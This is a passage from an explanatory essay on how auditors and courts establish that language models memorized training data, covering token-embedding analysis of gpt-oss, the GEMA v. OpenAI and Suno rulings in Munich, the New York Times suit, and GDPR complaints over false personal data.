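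So a calibrated comparison again lets auditors infer that the model learned the text from its training data in some form, but not that the data included a particular file. The distinction may matter little in a dispute over scrambled copies, since whoever made them must have had the whole text.

### Traces in the token embeddings

When a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors can also search them for traces of the training data. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but described the data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. An analysis published that September examined the models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. OpenAI had used the same vocabulary for several models, including GPT-5.

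The analysis began with the length of each embedding:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

Training changes a token's embedding when the token appears in the data. Weight decay, a routine step that shrinks a model's weights, pulls the embedding towards zero. A token that never appears should therefore end up with a short embedding. About 936 tokens had embeddings with lengths of around 2, compared with more than 200 for the longest. The tokens with the longest embeddings included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

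An embedding's length alone is weak evidence that the models saw these phrases in training. OpenAI built the vocabulary in a separate step, possibly from different text, and critics pointed out that many things affect an embedding's length. The argument about short embeddings also assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to them and used separate weights for the model's input and output.

A second test avoids most of these objections. The analysis used 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. Models in the GPT-5 and gpt-oss families were asked, four times each, to translate them and name the language. A model receives each token as a single unit, without direct access to its characters, so it has to learn the meaning from training. The models translated some tokens correctly every time and never translated others correctly, as one would expect if only some had appeared in the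 training data.

This is reasonable evidence that the models had seen the phrases, but not that OpenAI had trained the models on adult websites. The same phrases appear on GitHub, in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block. Phrases with more search results on GitHub tended to get more correct translations (rank correlation 0.448), but those phrases may also be more common everywhere else. An unprompted match is likewise evidence of which text a model saw, but not of where that text came from.

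The method works on single tokens, so it can't show whether a novel or an article was in the training data. It also produced an answer that could be mistaken for uncued reproduction. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". One word is too short to show that the model was reciting anything, and the two words are close in meaning. More likely, the Abkhaz token appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn to write it.

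### Who makes a copy that nobody asked for

Courts have mostly dealt with copies that someone asked for. In the leading German case, GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and turned off web search in the customised chatbots they used.

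OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data but denied that its models stored them. It argued that the user makes any copy, because the prompt determines what the model writes. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by trying prompts several times and by describing its customised chatbots as experts in song lyrics. GEMA replied that such simple prompts could not have provoked the answers and that OpenAI controlled the training data, the training and the filters.

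The court agreed with GEMA. OpenAI had chosen the data, designed the models and trained them, and GEMA's prompts had not specified the content of the answers. Triggering the copying with a prompt did not make the user the one who copied. Euronews (2025) quotes the court: "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this".

The court accepted that responsibility might shift to a user who provokes an output. OpenAI had given the example of a prompt with 13 riddles whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. Such riddles would work equally well for a sentence the model had never seen, because they supply every word. The output is no more evidence of memorization than a sentence the model was told to repeat.

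| What the user enters | Does it supply the text? | Who makes the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a named song's lyrics | No | The operator, according to the Munich court |
| Riddles whose answers spell out the lyrics | Yes | Possibly the user |
| One word repeated hundreds of times | No | The court did not decide |
| A question about something else | No | The court did not decide, but its reasons point to the operator |

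The third row is difficult because "provoke" can mean two things. Someone who makes ChatGPT repeat a word until it breaks down deliberately causes unusual behaviour, but contributes none of the text that follows. The court contrasted GEMA's prompts with the riddles partly because the riddles were complicated and partly because they led away from the meaning of the lyrics. A repeated word is simple, but unrelated to the text it brings out.

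If asking for a song by name doesn't make the user responsible for the copying, an ordinary question on another subject surely doesn't either. The court found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorization since 2021, when the GPT-2 extraction study, co-written by an OpenAI employee, appeared. The court also cited the later work by Nasr and colleagues on ChatGPT. OpenAI could repeat its argument that an operator can't know in advance what a prompt will produce, but it would struggle to call uncued copying unforeseeable, because nobody had requested much of the text copied in both studies.

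### What a claimant would have to prove

The court found several infringements, and uncued output would affect them differently. It held that the output was a copy, both in the memory of the user's device and in the stored chat history, and that reasoning applies whatever the user asked for. It also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, which requires that people can get them at a place and time of their choice. If a song appeared only by accident, very rarely and in unrelated answers, nobody could get it when they wanted, so a claimant would probably also have to show that a simple request could produce it.

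Memorization would also be harder to prove. The Munich court compared the outputs with lyrics that OpenAI admitted were in the training data, and ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the songs. But the protected parts could be short. One song's recognisable part was 15 words over four lines, and another's was a 25-word chorus. Both are shorter than the usual 50-token minimum (about 37 words) for an untargeted match, so a search by that standard could miss a passage long enough to infringe copyright.

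The court suggested measuring the probability the model assigns to the text when the training data is unknown. This probability is high for memorized content, but also for predictable content, as with the Roman numerals. Cooper and colleagues warn that litigants now often cite research on extraction without checking whether the evidence supports the claim. An expert witness who reported a high probability would also need to report the probabilities of comparable unseen lyrics.

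The source of a text can matter legally even when it does not affect the output. German and EU law allow text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use. OpenAI said that it had respected website files used to exclude crawlers, and that nobody could expect it to name every page from which it had taken the lyrics. GEMA argued that OpenAI had to show that no valid reservation applied to any of its sources. An uncued match would not have helped either side identify those pages. The dispute over reservations did not decide the case, because the court held that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data but not text that remains memorized in the model.

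The ruling that a memorized text is itself a copy could cover much more text than claims about output. Cooper and colleagues found good evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The Munich court requires that people be able to perceive the work, even if only indirectly and with technical help. A passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to generate may be memorized in the statistical sense and still fail that requirement. The court did not have to decide how difficult extraction can be before a memorized text no longer counts as a copy, because simple prompts had produced all nine songs in recognisable form.

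OpenAI has appealed, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' page *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice a related question in case C-250/25, which concerns Google's chatbot and a press publisher. The question is whether the provider infringes the publisher's rights when a user's prompt quotes or refers to an article and the chatbot's response contains part of that article. Such a prompt points to the article, so the ruling may not settle cases where the prompt contains no cue.

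The same court, Munich Regional Court I, ruled against the song generator Suno in its *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorization as copying and compared it to lossy formats such as JPEG and MP3, which store a work without keeping every detail. An English court had taken the opposite view in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because the model did not store the pictures. Under the English approach, a claimant who had only an unprompted picture would have to base the claim on that picture rather than on the model.

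### When the plaintiff writes the prompts

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced its articles. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, had used deceptive prompts that included parts of the articles, and had broken the terms of use. It also said that ordinary people do not use ChatGPT this way. The *Times* answered that it had used the opening words of its articles to look for evidence of copying, and that the model had produced the rest.

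In effect the *Times* had run a prefix test. The prompts were strong cues, but they didn't contain the paragraphs that followed, and a model wouldn't produce several hundred words of an unseen article by luck, however many attempts were made. The number of attempts does matter for estimating how often such copies appear. If the newspaper made 30,000 attempts to get its 100 examples, the success rate was one in 300, even with prompts chosen to elicit the articles. The examples are therefore good evidence that the model had memorized articles, but we can learn little from them about what ordinary users receive.

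Under US law, direct infringement generally requires that the defendant's own conduct caused the copy. In the 2008 Cablevision case, the federal appeals court in New York held that customers, not the cable company, made the copies on a remote video recorder, because they chose what to record. OpenAI can argue that a user who prompts ChatGPT with an article is in a similar position. The comparison fails when the prompt never pointed at the reproduced text, because the user didn't choose it. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't choose the text either, but it did choose the training data.

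In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, allowed most of the copyright claims to proceed, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. That November a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and that disclosing them would invade users' privacy.

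For uncued reproduction, the unrelated conversations are the useful ones. Experts could search the answers for long passages from the *Times*, leaving out conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web or the user had pasted in an article. If they found none in a representative sample of 20 million, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about

3 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00000015

or one in 6.7 million conversations. If they found some, OpenAI could no longer attribute all the copying to the newspaper's prompts.

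### Complaints about personal data

False or private details in model output have also led to data-protection complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask them to correct or delete it. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data-protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

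In both cases the prompt named the person, so the company could look for the name and block the answer. That would not help Fernando, whose callers hadn't asked for him by name. His case also fits awkwardly with a right to correction, because the number really is his and is wrong only when given as the pharmacy's.

Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because it stores fragments of words and the relations between them instead of records about people. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what a chatbot writes but not over the model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter position that December. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant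 chance that someone could extract that data directly or obtain it, even unintentionally, through queries.

The wording on intention covers someone who asks for a helpline and gets a stranger's phone number. A developer that wants to call its model anonymous therefore has to check whether the model reveals personal data to people who ask for something else, as well as to people who try to extract it.
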